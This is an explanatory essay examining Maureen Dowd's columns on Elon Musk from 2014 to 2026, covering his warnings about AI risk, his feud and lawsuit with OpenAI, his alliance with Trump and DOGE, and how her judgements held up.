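# Maureen Dowd on Elon Musk's AI company, his feud with OpenAI and his alliance with Trump

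## Who is Maureen Dowd, and what had she written about Musk and AI before 2023?

Maureen Dowd is an American journalist who has written an opinion column for the New York Times since 1995. She joined the paper in 1983 as a metropolitan reporter, moved to its Washington bureau in 1986, and won the 1999 Pulitzer Prize for Commentary for what The Pulitzer Prizes called "fresh and insightful" columns on the impact of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. She writes satirically, giving politicians nicknames, comparing them with film characters and exaggerating like a cartoonist. From early in her career, critics complained that she wrote too much about the person and too little about policy. She also writes long profiles of actors, media executives and technology founders. She is not a technology reporter, and her columns on AI seldom explain how the systems work.

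By 2014, Dowd was writing about Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, in her work on AI. She was interested in his alarm about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it. In 2017 she profiled him and his crusade against that danger. When she wrote about him from 2023 on, he had his own AI company and a quarrel with OpenAI, the laboratory he had helped to found, and he eventually became an ally of Donald Trump in Washington.

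### Her method

In 2025 Dowd discussed how she works with the actor David Duchovny on his podcast, in the Lemonada Media episode *Not Reading the Comments with Maureen Dowd*. "Politics is about people," she told him. The men she started out with in political reporting focused on the horse race and statistics, and she remembered one of them criticising her work as emotional and not intellectual. She thinks they missed the point, because a vote for president is about the most personal vote anyone casts. She traces Watergate, Vietnam and Iraq to the private "gremlins" of presidents rather than to calculations from data.

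Dowd draws on Shakespeare because she holds that human nature has not changed since he wrote, so a tragedy about envy or ambition is still a fair guide to the White House. She casts Dick Cheney as Iago to George W. Bush, and sees a good deal of Richard III, the villain who jokes with the audience about the bad thing he is going to do next, in Trump. She uses Greek myth in the same way, comparing Trump to Zeus with his thunderbolts and Musk to Dionysus because both men behave "capriciously and cruelly". She is drawn to people who have everything and then become their own worst enemy, a theme that a Shakespearean actor once pointed out to her.

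She also told Duchovny about taking a master's degree at Columbia late in her career. Her professors wanted a thesis backed by evidence, but she said that a journalist takes a small thing and universalises it, and that she never learned to do the reverse. This describes her columns fairly well. They tend to rest on a telling remark or a detail from a lunch, and leave the reader to think of the counterevidence. This habit can lead to errors, as in her 2016 column "Donald the Dove, Hillary the Hawk", which presented Trump as the less warlike candidate and cited his opposition to the invasion of Iraq, although reporters had already shown that he had supported it.

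Dowd also said in the interview that she carves people up only when they are presidents or politicians who "have it coming". For the long profiles she picks people she considers very talented, great leaders or larger than life. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *Notorious*, the 2025 book that collects many of these profiles, observed that she mostly does not challenge her subjects directly. She gets colourful quotations out of them and fills in the rest from people around them; for the Musk piece she talked to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Musk therefore entered her work as a profile subject and only later became a politician's ally and a target of her column. That change of genre explains some of the difference in tone between 2017 and 2025, regardless of how Musk himself had changed.

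### Musk in the 2014 column

In *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, a Times column of 8 July, Dowd (2014) reported warnings about AI that Musk had given in a CNBC interview. He said he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them in case of "scary outcomes", and he brought up *The Terminator*, in which the inventors do not expect their machines to turn evil. In a bracketed aside, Dowd wondered why Musk had not yet invented his own fragrance. Most of the rest of the column concerned Google, which had bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind that January. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, was aiming for machines that matched human intelligence by 2029. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, predicted a "time of abundance" in which people would have more time for their families.

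Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, was the sceptic in the column. He told Dowd that nobody had worked out how to make a robot that can think for itself, and that the companies had only made "a giant mash-up of real brains". His example was translation software, which takes matching phrases from the work of living translators, who aren't paid for it. Lanier thought the overlords to worry about were the Google founders, and he joked that Page would be the only person left with a secure job.

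Unlike the danger Musk described, this one does not depend on machines becoming intelligent. Dowd did not choose between the two men's views. She opened with Musk's rampaging robots and finished with Lanier's complaint, accusing Silicon Valley of "siphoning and pilfering human intelligence". Most of what she wrote about AI afterwards also combines fear of the machine with fear of the people who own it.

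### The 2017 profile

Vanity Fair published Dowd's "Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse" in March 2017. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017) summarised it within days, reporting that Musk was terrified of AI and thought Silicon Valley was rushing into it. He was afraid that his close friend Larry Page might create "something evil by accident". Business Insider's *Elon Musk is terrified that Google CEO Larry Page will accidentally create* quotes the same phrase from Ashlee Vance's earlier biography of Musk. Musk told Vance over dinner that Page's good nature was part of the problem, because Page assumed that machines would always do as people wished.

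Musk's best-known warning also predated the profile. In October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably "our biggest existential threat" and said that in building it "we are summoning the demon". He compared this to the story of the man with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure he can control the demon and turns out to be wrong. By May 2015 the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2015) had quoted both phrases in an essay on intelligent machines. Dowd's profile collected warnings that Musk had been giving in public for nearly three years, and added what the friends and rivals who were building the technology told her they thought of his alarm.

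Musk was pursuing several remedies. Newser listed a colony on Mars, partly as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity, and an early investment in DeepMind, which he had made to keep a "wary eye" on the laboratory, not to make money. He expected that within a few years people would be able to communicate with their computers through a "neural lace", a mesh implanted in the brain. A month after the profile, *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack* (Shen, 2017) reported that he had started a company to make such links because he wanted to "avoid AI becoming other". The idea is that if people merge with the machines, no separate species of machine will be left to turn against them. Dowd told Duchovny that Musk was also looking for a kill switch, her usual phrase for a reliable way to shut down an AI that has become dangerous.

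When OpenAI's founders announced the project, Fortune (2015) reported that they meant to fund AI research for non-commercial uses, share it widely and spend up to $1 billion on it. Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, a Fortune newsletter about the profile, quoted OpenAI's website, which gave its aim as having "a leading research institution" ready to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest by the time human-level AI arrived. Newser described OpenAI as a nonprofit meant to provide oversight, and Clancy called it an "ethics think tank", but both descriptions are a little off, because a watchdog would not have needed to be a leading research institution. From the beginning, one of Musk's answers to dangerous AI was to build AI in what he considered better hands.

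Musk's remark about the emperors explains that reasoning. "It's great when the emperor is Marcus Aurelius," he told Dowd, but "not so great" when it is Caligula. Marcus Aurelius is remembered as a philosopher and Caligula as a tyrant, though the two held much the same powers. Dowd (2026), in *Many close to AI's recent developments are leaving*, recalled his point that humanity's fate depended on not letting the algorithms be hidden away and concentrated in the hands of technology and government elites. The argument applies even to an AI that never rebels, because a perfectly obedient system gives its owner enormous power and nobody can guarantee who the next owner will be. A laboratory that shares its research might help against that danger, while Mars and the neural lace would not. Dowd has kept returning to the line. In *ChatGPT opens a Pandora's box of existential fears*, Dowd (2023) presented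 it only as an expression of his "AI angst", without the explanation about elites.

Not everyone Dowd spoke to believed that fear was Musk's motive. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had just left the Chinese search company Baidu, told her it was fascinating how quickly Musk had "inserted himself into the conversation on A.I." and said Musk was right about how much value the technology would create. Ng seemed to be suggesting that Musk had noticed a market. According to Newser's summary, other critics called Musk a "drama queen" who was polishing his brand, and Zuckerberg was also "throwing shade". Vance, who had spent a long time with Musk for the biography, defended his sincerity. He told Dowd that "Elon is brutally logical" and that when Musk played the scenario through in his head, it ended badly for people.

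After reading the profile, Clancy suspected that Musk was protesting too much, since Tesla's self-driving cars depend on machine learning and so, she wrote, do SpaceX's rockets. But she decided that his motives might not matter, because he was making people think about the risk either way. That was a reasonable enough judgement of his warnings in 2017, but his motives are harder to set aside once he runs an AI company. Dowd's readers would later find the contradiction glaring, and Clancy had already noticed it in her newsletter the week the profile appeared.

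### The 2020 interview and the 2021 column

Dowd interviewed Musk again for the Times in July 2020, in "Elon Musk, Blasting Off in Domestic Bliss" (also available in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk*). He told her that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, which would make things "unstable or weird" but not necessarily disastrous. He said smart people overlooked this because they could not imagine a computer as smart as themselves. Zuckerberg had called him "hysterical", and Dowd conceded that his talk of good against evil might be a way to recruit the best people and that he was "a grandmaster at marketing". But she concluded that he "really does want to save the world".

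Musk was not yet an ally of Trump. He had sat on Trump's business advisory councils early in the first term and left them when Trump pulled out of the Paris climate agreement. When Dowd asked how he felt about Trump calling him one of the country's great geniuses, Musk said he would take the compliment.

By autumn 2021, Dowd had adopted Musk's warning as her own. In *What will a world of artificial intelligence look like?*, a column on the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dowd (2021) wrote "I agree with Elon Musk" and said that building AI without a kill switch is summoning the demon. Schmidt expected that humans would have to coexist with very smart machines that did not think like them, but he did not share the fear of a robot overlord a thousand times smarter than people. He worried more about an AI that became a child's best friend, or a ship's computer that gave the captain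 24 seconds to fire on a missile that might not be there.

Lanier also appeared in this column, dismissing the whole subject as a "science-fiction fantasy" that could become "a giant, false god". Dowd then wrote that whether people will lose control to AI may be an out-of-date question, because technology is already manipulating them. She pointed to conspiracy theories spreading online and to teenage girls made miserable by Instagram. This was an odd point to make a few paragraphs after agreeing with Musk about the demon, but she had treated the two worries as related since 2014, without ever asking which of them a kill switch would solve.

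### Dates

Dowd's later columns refer to these events:

- **11 December 2015:** Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **July 2023:** Musk launches xAI, a for-profit AI company that competes with OpenAI and Google.
- **29 February 2024:** Musk sues OpenAI in a California state court.
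- **13 July 2024:** Musk endorses Trump for president.
- **5 August 2024:** Musk files a new suit against OpenAI in federal court.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump, on the first day of his second term, sets up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Musk leads.
- **End of May 2025:** Musk leaves DOGE.
- **Early June 2025:** Musk and Trump break with each other in public.

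## Whose side did she take in Musk's quarrel with OpenAI?

In December 2023 Dowd took Musk's side. She treated him as the founder who still worried about the danger of AI and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as the one who had stopped worrying. By January 2025 she was laughing at both. Nothing in the later column suggests she had learned anything new about OpenAI, but Musk had meanwhile become Trump's ally. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit supports much of what she wrote about OpenAI but makes her 2023 portrait of Musk look much too kind.

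### "Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse"

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and five days later he had his job back. Dowd's column on the affair, "Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse", appeared on 2 December. She began with an episode of the television series *The Twilight Zone*, which she called "the story of OpenAI". In it, aliens land and give world leaders a book. Government cryptographers translate the title as "To Serve Man", which reassures everybody, and find out too late that it is a cookbook, after people have begun to travel to the aliens' planet.

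The joke is harsher than the story Dowd then told. The aliens mean to eat people from the start, whereas she described founders who made high-minded promises and a chief executive who later lost interest in them. She heard those promises herself in 2016, when she interviewed Musk, Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman at their makeshift office in San Francisco. Sutskever, the group's leading scientist, told her that they were "explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves". Brockman said it was not enough to make the technology and "toss it over the fence" for the world to deal with. They presented themselves, she wrote, as a Praetorian guard against runaway AI. Seven years later she found OpenAI tossing "a lot of alarming stuff over the fence" and Altman "less interested in peril than investors".

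Dowd conceded Musk's "manic edge", his offensive tweets and his odd-looking truck, but said that he had been "passionate in working against rogue A.I." and had lost sleep and friends over it. Her main example of a lost friend was Larry Page of Google, who called Musk "a specist" for siding with the human species and broke with him after Musk hired Sutskever away. She also retold a scene from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which Musk summoned Altman in February 2023 and asked him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. Soon afterwards Musk tweeted that he was confused about how a nonprofit he had given $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, and asked why, if this was legal, everyone didn't do it. Dowd quoted only one word of Altman's response, "jerk", from an interview with Kara Swisher.

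The column ends by comparing the two men's temperaments. Musk is awkward and has what Isaacson calls a "demon mode", while Altman is smooth with investors and lawmakers, and a scientist described him to Dowd as "weirdly adorable". She asked whether we want someone with a sunny disposition about AI, answered no, and gave Musk the last word, a warning that the apocalypse could come at any moment. Presumably she meant that a cheerful person will not look hard enough for what might go wrong. But Altman had not always been cheerful. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", a remark Streitfeld quoted in *What Elon Musk's legal clash with Sam Altman is really about*, a New York Times article from the opening week of the trial. Altman and Musk, who was at least as gloomy, both helped to found an AI laboratory that same year, so fear doesn't seem to have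 held either of them back.

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reprinted the column under the headline *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse*. Dowd did not use the phrase "the good guy", though it is a fair reading of her. Her silence about xAI, which Musk had launched that July, undermines that reading. The full Times text never mentions xAI, so the editors of the reprints did not cut it. Readers learned that Altman was running "a for-profit outfit" but not that Musk now had one in the same business.

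### Stargate and "Fast Times at West Wing High"

Dowd called Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI a "legal feud" in her column of 25 January 2025, "Fast Times at West Wing High". The Irish Times ran it as *How Silicon Valley's tech moguls discovered a new toy* (2025), the toy being the president. When Dowd toured Silicon Valley in 2017 for her magazine profile, its leaders barely noticed Washington. By 2025 they were giving Trump money, flattering him and fighting over him.

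That week Trump had announced Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build computing infrastructure for AI. The partners planned to spend about $100 billion, with a goal of $500 billion by the end of Trump's term. Trump showed off Altman at the White House, although he knew about the lawsuit. Musk, who by then had an office in the West Wing, "went bananas (or more bananas)" on X, Dowd wrote, and said the partners did not have the money. Altman said Musk was wrong, and Musk dug up old tweets in which Altman had criticised Trump. Trump's aides were furious with Musk for disparaging a project the president had just called "monumental". Trump shrugged it off, saying that Musk "hates one of the people" involved and that he had "certain hatreds" of his own. Dowd wondered whether Trump had courted Altman to remind Musk that Trump was the only star.

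She did not take a side in the lawsuit, and gave each position half a sentence. Musk accused Altman of deserting the original mission by turning a nonprofit into a for-profit. Altman's allies thought Musk was just jealous that the young crew in the makeshift office had "blasted off" a few years after he left. In 2023 she had written of "Silicon Valley boys with their toys" but set Musk apart as the one who lost sleep over the danger. In 2025 she counted him among the boys, and mentioned "summoning the demon" only as an example of how some of the moguls used to be wary.

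She was no kinder to Altman. She quoted him gushing on X that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him", as if it were unprompted. According to the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2025), Musk had reposted a 2021 tweet in which Altman thanked the investor Reid Hoffman for helping to defeat Trump, and Altman was explaining why he no longer felt that way. The post was still flattery, but Altman wrote it while under attack from Musk, who had an office down the hall from the president.

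Yglesias also quoted a remark more damaging to Musk, in which Altman told him that what was great for the country was not always "optimal for your companies". Dowd reduced this to "Musk was wrong". She again left out xAI, so her readers could consider principle and envy as Musk's motives but could not see that he might be attacking a competitor.

### What Musk gave and what he wanted

In 2023 Dowd quoted, without comment, a wrong figure of $100 million for Musk's donations to OpenAI. *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026), a Mother Jones article on the trial, reports that he gave about $38 million over four years and had offered up to $1 billion behind the scenes. The inflated figure made him look like a much bigger donor than he was, but his complaint does not depend on the amount, because a donor of $38 million can also object to what becomes of a charity.

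Dowd also did not answer Musk's question about legality. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, asked a similar question of Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, who said that a nonprofit may own a business and earn profits as long as it does not distribute them to shareholders. A donor who dislikes the result can stop giving, but generally cannot sue unless somebody lied to get the money. Brunson also claimed that the nonprofit keeps all the gains from the business, but this is hard to accept because, as Streitfeld noted, employees and investors such as Microsoft own shares in OpenAI alongside its foundation.

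The founders' emails do more to undercut the 2023 column's portrait of Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Musk agreed with him about Google. He testified that after Page called him a "speciesist," he came to fear any one person controlling AI.

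Two years later he asked to be that person, at least for a while. OpenAI (2024) stated that in early 2017 the founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and that by the summer they and Musk had agreed on a for-profit company as the next step. That autumn he demanded majority ownership, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive, and in September he registered a company for the purpose. "I would unequivocally have initial control," he wrote in an email quoted by Straight Arrow News in *OpenAI releases emails showing Elon Musk asked for control of the company*, though he added that this would be temporary. His co-founders did not trust the promise and answered that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI better than humans), as ABC News reported in *OpenAI's legal battle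 with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They were applying to Musk his own argument about good and bad emperors, which he had made to Dowd and Vanity Fair had printed that March.

OpenAI chose and published many of these documents while defending itself against Musk, so they favour its case. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* stresses that he had wanted majority equity partly to help accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. But Musk's lawyers also found useful material, mostly in the private journal of Brockman, who had told Dowd about the fence. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if they set up a company three months later, "then it was a lie". The journal makes Dowd's cookbook comparison more convincing than it was on the evidence she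 had at the time.

### Why the board fired Altman

Dowd admitted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew why the board had fired Altman. She suggested that Altman might have provoked Sutskever, a board member, by reducing his role, and she wondered whether the directors had seen some leap in the technology that frightened them.

The board had said only that Altman was not "consistently candid" with it. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed his removal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified about a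 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

Dowd's instinct that a clash of personalities lay behind the firing has therefore held up better than her guess about a frightening breakthrough. But the two explanations overlap somewhat, because if Toner is right, Altman was less than candid about safety, among other things.

### The verdict

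The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a business, remove Altman and Brockman, and award more than $130 billion, which he said should go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

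The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival, as Law360 noted in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore doesn't settle which of Dowd's two half-sentences was right.

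Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, the Washington Examiner reported in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but the timing did matter. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about and supported the plan for a for-profit arm, and sued only once OpenAI had become a formidable competitor to xAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity but had objected to "stealing the charity". The brief that xAI filed with a federal appeals court in August 2026, reported in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), belongs to a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain xAI's trade secrets.

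### Is the feud a distraction?

Karen Hao, a journalist and the author of a critical book on OpenAI, thinks the attention to Musk and Altman is misplaced. Before the trial ended, she wrote that nothing about it would change "the imperial drive of these companies" to gather data and capital, displace labour and embed themselves in the state. The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side* quoted her and gave examples. Brockman helped to launch a political fund that raised more than $75 million for the 2026 midterms. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over 27 gas turbines that it says the company installed illegally to power a data centre near Memphis, and the Justice Department was considering whether to intervene. In 2025 local opposition blocked or stalled nearly 50 data centre projects, worth at least $156 billion.

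The objection applies strongly to "Fast Times at West Wing High". Dowd wrote one sentence about a plan to invest $500 billion and several paragraphs about who was cross about it. She did not ask where the data centres would go or what the companies expected from the government in return. The events of 2017 also support Hao's argument. Musk and his co-founders fought bitterly over who should be in charge, but by OpenAI's account they all agreed that they needed a for-profit company because computing power cost so much.

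Dowd had already answered this in her 2023 column, where she wrote that "as with Shakespeare, personality clashes are shaping life-or-death decisions". OpenAI's history gives her view a lot of support. The company exists partly because of an argument between Musk and Page at Page's house. Musk did not gain control of it because his co-founders did not trust him, and in 2023 it was without Altman, its chief executive, for five days because the directors did not trust him.

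Weak regulation strengthens her case, because when the law requires so little of a company, more depends on what its owner is like. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, told Streitfeld that AI is "less regulated in America than sandwiches". Tegmark also valued trials for bringing out information that the public could not otherwise get. Brockman's journal is a good example, since it came to light because one billionaire had a grudge against another.

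Hao better explains why OpenAI became a business, which would probably have happened under Musk too, but Dowd better explains why Musk and Altman ended up with a company each. That matters to everybody else if the two companies behave differently, and there is some sign that they do on safety. Dowd had preferred Musk in 2023, but Streitfeld reported that the Future of Life Institute gave his company, xAI, an overall grade of D and OpenAI a C plus.

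## What did she think Musk's alliance with Trump meant for government and for AI?

Dowd thought the alliance put the federal government in the hands of two vain men who enjoyed breaking it, and left nobody in Washington to protect the public from AI. Her scorn for Musk's cost-cutting has held up well, and by the end of 2025 even Musk was defending the cuts only weakly. She was right that the friendship would end badly but mostly wrong about why, and she did not expect him to come back as a donor. She exaggerated about AI, because politicians of both parties were soon arguing about how to regulate it. But by late 2026 companies still faced no binding federal rules on testing their most advanced systems.

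### The "first buddy"

Soon after the 2024 election, Dowd wrote a column that the Irish Times ran as *Donald Trump and Elon Musk is hardly a match made to last*. Melania Trump seemed to have little interest in being first lady, so Dowd jokingly gave the role to Musk and called him "Elonia". The joke drew on reporting that Musk had sat in on Trump's calls with the presidents of Turkey and Ukraine, met Iran's ambassador to the United Nations and attended most of the job interviews for the new administration. Some of Trump's advisers complained that Musk was pushing his own agenda.

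Dowd gave two reasons for the attachment between Musk and Trump. She thought they were alike, both "highchair kings" and relentless trolls who would say anything to promote themselves. She also thought each had something the other wanted. Trump craved the respect of the elites he denounced, and Musk had put about $150 million into a political committee that backed Trump. Musk was a "glorified" defence contractor with every reason to stay close to the president.

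These explanations imply different behavior, since a contractor protecting his contracts would know when to keep quiet and a man with the attitude of a "spoiled rotten 11-year-old" would not. Dowd did not say which she expected from Musk. She noticed that he was "globalism personified" and that Trump was trying to strangle globalism. The observation proved shrewd. By April 2025, she was reporting in "Trump's Vicious Sewing Circle" that Musk had called Trump's trade adviser "dumber than a sack of bricks" in a spat over Teslas and tariffs.

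### DOGE and its "lost boys"

Dowd's main attack on DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting effort, was "Musk's Lost Boys and Trump's Mean Girls" (8 February 2025; reprinted in the Everett Herald as *Musk's 'Lost Boys' join Trump's 'Mean Girls' ethic to gut it all*). She wrote that one "Emperor of Chaos" was unfortunate and that letting two run the government was "simply asking for it". The lost boys were Musk's young staff, who arrived at federal agencies with backpacks and bags of Doritos, got into the government's most sensitive data and made officials justify their jobs. Few outsiders knew who they were or what they were doing. One of them, aged 19, had lost an earlier internship for leaking company secrets.

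She agreed that the government needed to rein in spending, but she found the contempt for Congress and the law "reprehensible", along with the glee with which Musk's team erased jobs and programmes "as if there is no human cost". The Trump biographer Tim O'Brien explained this attitude by saying that rich and powerful men don't care whether the government rescues a town from a flood, because they never have to live through one.

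The column contains very little about how the cuts hurt people. Dowd reported that DOGE had posted pictures of the entrance to the US Agency for International Development, which distributed American foreign aid, before and after the agency's name was stripped off. She did not mention anyone who depended on the aid. The pictures are good evidence of the mood of the people making the cuts, which is what she usually looks for, but they can't show how much harm the cuts did.

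A week later, in "Who Will Stand Up to Trump at High Noon?" (15 February 2025), she cast the two men as the bullies in a western and said they were cutting agencies "with no precision, transparency or decency". Most of this repeated the earlier column, but she also quoted Trump on Musk's recent meeting with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Trump admitted that he did not know whether Musk was there for the government or for his companies, and said, "I assume he wants to do business in India." That remark strongly supports Dowd's charge that the pair were "working for themselves", at least in Musk's case.

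By the time Musk left, Dowd could judge DOGE by its results. In "Tech Bro Had to Go" (31 May 2025), she wrote that it had created "more volatility than value" and that Musk had acknowledged that his dream of cutting $1 trillion was a fantasy. Her next column, which the Irish Times carried in June, quoted a Washington Post report that the administration was scrambling to rehire many of the people it had dismissed. In some cases their absence had put weather forecasting and drug approvals at risk. Musk's own assessment was similar. That December, he told an interviewer that DOGE had been only "somewhat successful" and that he should have worked on his companies instead (Barrow, 2025, *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only 'somewhat successful'*).

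Dowd was less consistent about who was in charge. In February she described Musk and Trump as two emperors running the country together. In May she wrote that Trump had merely deputised Musk to take revenge on "the bureaucracy" and give the impression of cutting waste, since Trump, who had been through six bankruptcies, "doesn't really care about spending". In June she wrote that Trump had given Musk "free rein". If the May version is right, DOGE failed by Musk's standard but did roughly what Trump wanted.

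### "A new species" and the Trump bot

AI hardly appears in these columns. In the "Lost Boys" column, Dowd wrote that the Silicon Valley elite did not care about old Washington with its laws and taxes, and were "cocky about creating a new world, shaped by a new species, A.I." She seems to have meant that people who expect machines to remake everything will not try hard to preserve a government department. A few lines earlier she had joked that the dismissed workers were "only carbon-based beings", which made the treatment of civil servants a preview of how the new world would treat people in general.

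She cited nobody who had said they wanted this. In her Lemonada Media interview with Duchovny, she recalled the investor Peter Thiel's line that conscious AI would be like extraterrestrials landing on Earth, but expecting conscious AI is different from wanting it. The charge fits Musk especially badly, since Larry Page had called him a "specist". She also wrote in the same column that Trump and Musk wanted revenge on the government, which would explain the firings without any desire for a new species.

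The column ends with a satire about a "Trump bot". Dowd imagined Musk and the lost boys building an AI double of Trump for his 80th birthday, a talking head on video that learned to imitate him from his press appearances and tweets. Jaron Lanier, her usual sceptic about AI, told her that Trump would be "an unusually easy person to plausibly fake". In Lanier's continuation of the story, people get used to the bot and begin to treat it as the president, and it runs in the next election. Its defenders tell the Supreme Court that the two-term limit does not apply, because the bot isn't really the president and "A.I.s are people, too."

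The legal argument is absurd because it needs the bot to be Trump for the voters but somebody else for the courts. But the story makes a serious point about how people might lose control to AI. They aren't fooled for long, but they stop minding the difference, and power passes to whoever runs the software without the machine rebelling or outwitting anyone. That is why Dowd hails a president "engineered by Elon Musk". If AI is only a mash-up of real people's work, as Lanier had told her in 2014, then calling such a system a person mainly helps its owner, who can act through it and let it take the responsibility. Dowd did not seem to notice that she had called AI "a new species" a few paragraphs before, which is the habit Lanier was mocking.

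The satire also shows how far her opinion of Musk had fallen. In 2017 he had warned her about what a Caligula might do with AI, but in the satire she imagined him building a Caligula.

### The break

On 30 May 2025 Trump gave Musk a golden ceremonial key in the Oval Office and promised that "Elon's really not leaving." Dowd wrote that "one of the most flamboyant, destructive bromances in government history" had petered out. Within a week they were insulting each other on their rival social networks. Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, which could add more than $3 trillion to the debt, and called Trump ungrateful for the nearly $300 million Musk had spent on Republicans. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. He said he had asked Musk to leave because Musk was "wearing thin", and that Musk "just went CRAZY" over losing government support for electric cars.

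Dowd wrote in her June column that Trump was annoyed that Musk's candidate to run NASA had donated to top Democrats, that Musk had planned to attend a Pentagon briefing on strategy against China, and that Musk had publicly criticised the tariffs and the bill. She noted that Trump had not minded the head of SpaceX choosing the head of NASA. She thought Musk had been naive about power, and compared this with an exchange she had reported in 2017, in which another technology leader had to explain to him that he could not escape AI by going to Mars because it would follow him there.

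She then compared the quarrel to *Frankenstein*. When she studied the novel as a graduate student, its scientist had reminded her of the men in Silicon Valley who were too pleased with their experiments to think about what AI might do. In her version of the quarrel, Musk created one monster by using his money to put Trump in office, and Trump created another by giving Musk power over "a world he knew nothing about". The comparison is neat, but it turned a story about AI into another story about two personalities, and her readers learned nothing about what the break might mean for AI policy.

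### How good were her forecasts?

In November 2024 Dowd predicted that the alliance would end the first time a magazine cover described Musk as a younger, taller, better-looking "co-president". The following February, Time ran an illustrated cover showing him behind the president's Resolute Desk. This was close to what she had imagined, and she suggested that Musk might have declared his love for Trump on X to soothe any jealousy. The alliance lasted almost four more months, and she did not list a magazine among the causes of its end.

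Dowd made a more substantial forecast in February. Trump cares about being popular and Musk doesn't, she wrote, so their relationship would probably last until Musk cut so many benefits that Trump's own voters turned on the president. That spring she thought this was coming true. In an interview with Katie Couric, *NYT Columnist Maureen Dowd: Trump's Become the "Emperor of Chaos"*, she said that Trump voters were "already wary" of Musk and DOGE. She saw a Wisconsin Supreme Court election as a referendum on Musk, because a liberal had easily beaten a candidate he had heavily funded. But Democrats voted in that election too, so the result is poor evidence of what Trump's own voters thought. By the end of May she had added that Musk's approval rating had collapsed and that Trump did not want to see the headline "Trump Cuts Social Security".

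Musk's unpopularity probably did make him easier to drop, and Dowd deserves some credit for seeing that. But the break itself was almost the reverse of what she had predicted. Musk was angry that the bill did too little to control spending, and by Dowd's account the bill, not DOGE, would cut healthcare coverage for the poor. She also predicted more broadly that it would all end in tears, but she conceded in February that everyone in Washington expected the two to collide.

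In her columns at the time, Dowd did not allow for what happened during and after the 2026 midterms. *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on Republican races, much more than in 2024, and was the election's biggest spender. Democrats flipped nine Senate seats, took both houses of Congress and won every statewide race in Texas, where Musk had spent heavily. ABC News' *Musk regrets nearly $500 million midterm elections spending, says he's not MAGA* (2026) reports that on 18 November he said he felt "pretty foolish" about having spent so much and that he was "not MAGA". He did not say, though, that he had backed the wrong party.

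Dowd's view of the alliance as a transaction explains this return better than her view of the two men as overgrown children. Their temperaments ended the friendship, but each still had uses for the other. In her May 2025 column, she had noted in brackets that Trump wanted the $100 million Musk had pledged to his political operation, and that aside was a better guide to 2026 than either of her forecasts.

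### Was anyone left to regulate AI?

Dowd told Duchovny in 2025 that the "lords of the cloud" had taken over Washington and that DOGE's young men were getting rid of the watchdogs and inspectors. She said that nobody was looking out for the public and that regulation of AI was "not even being discussed anymore", then added that "it never was really".

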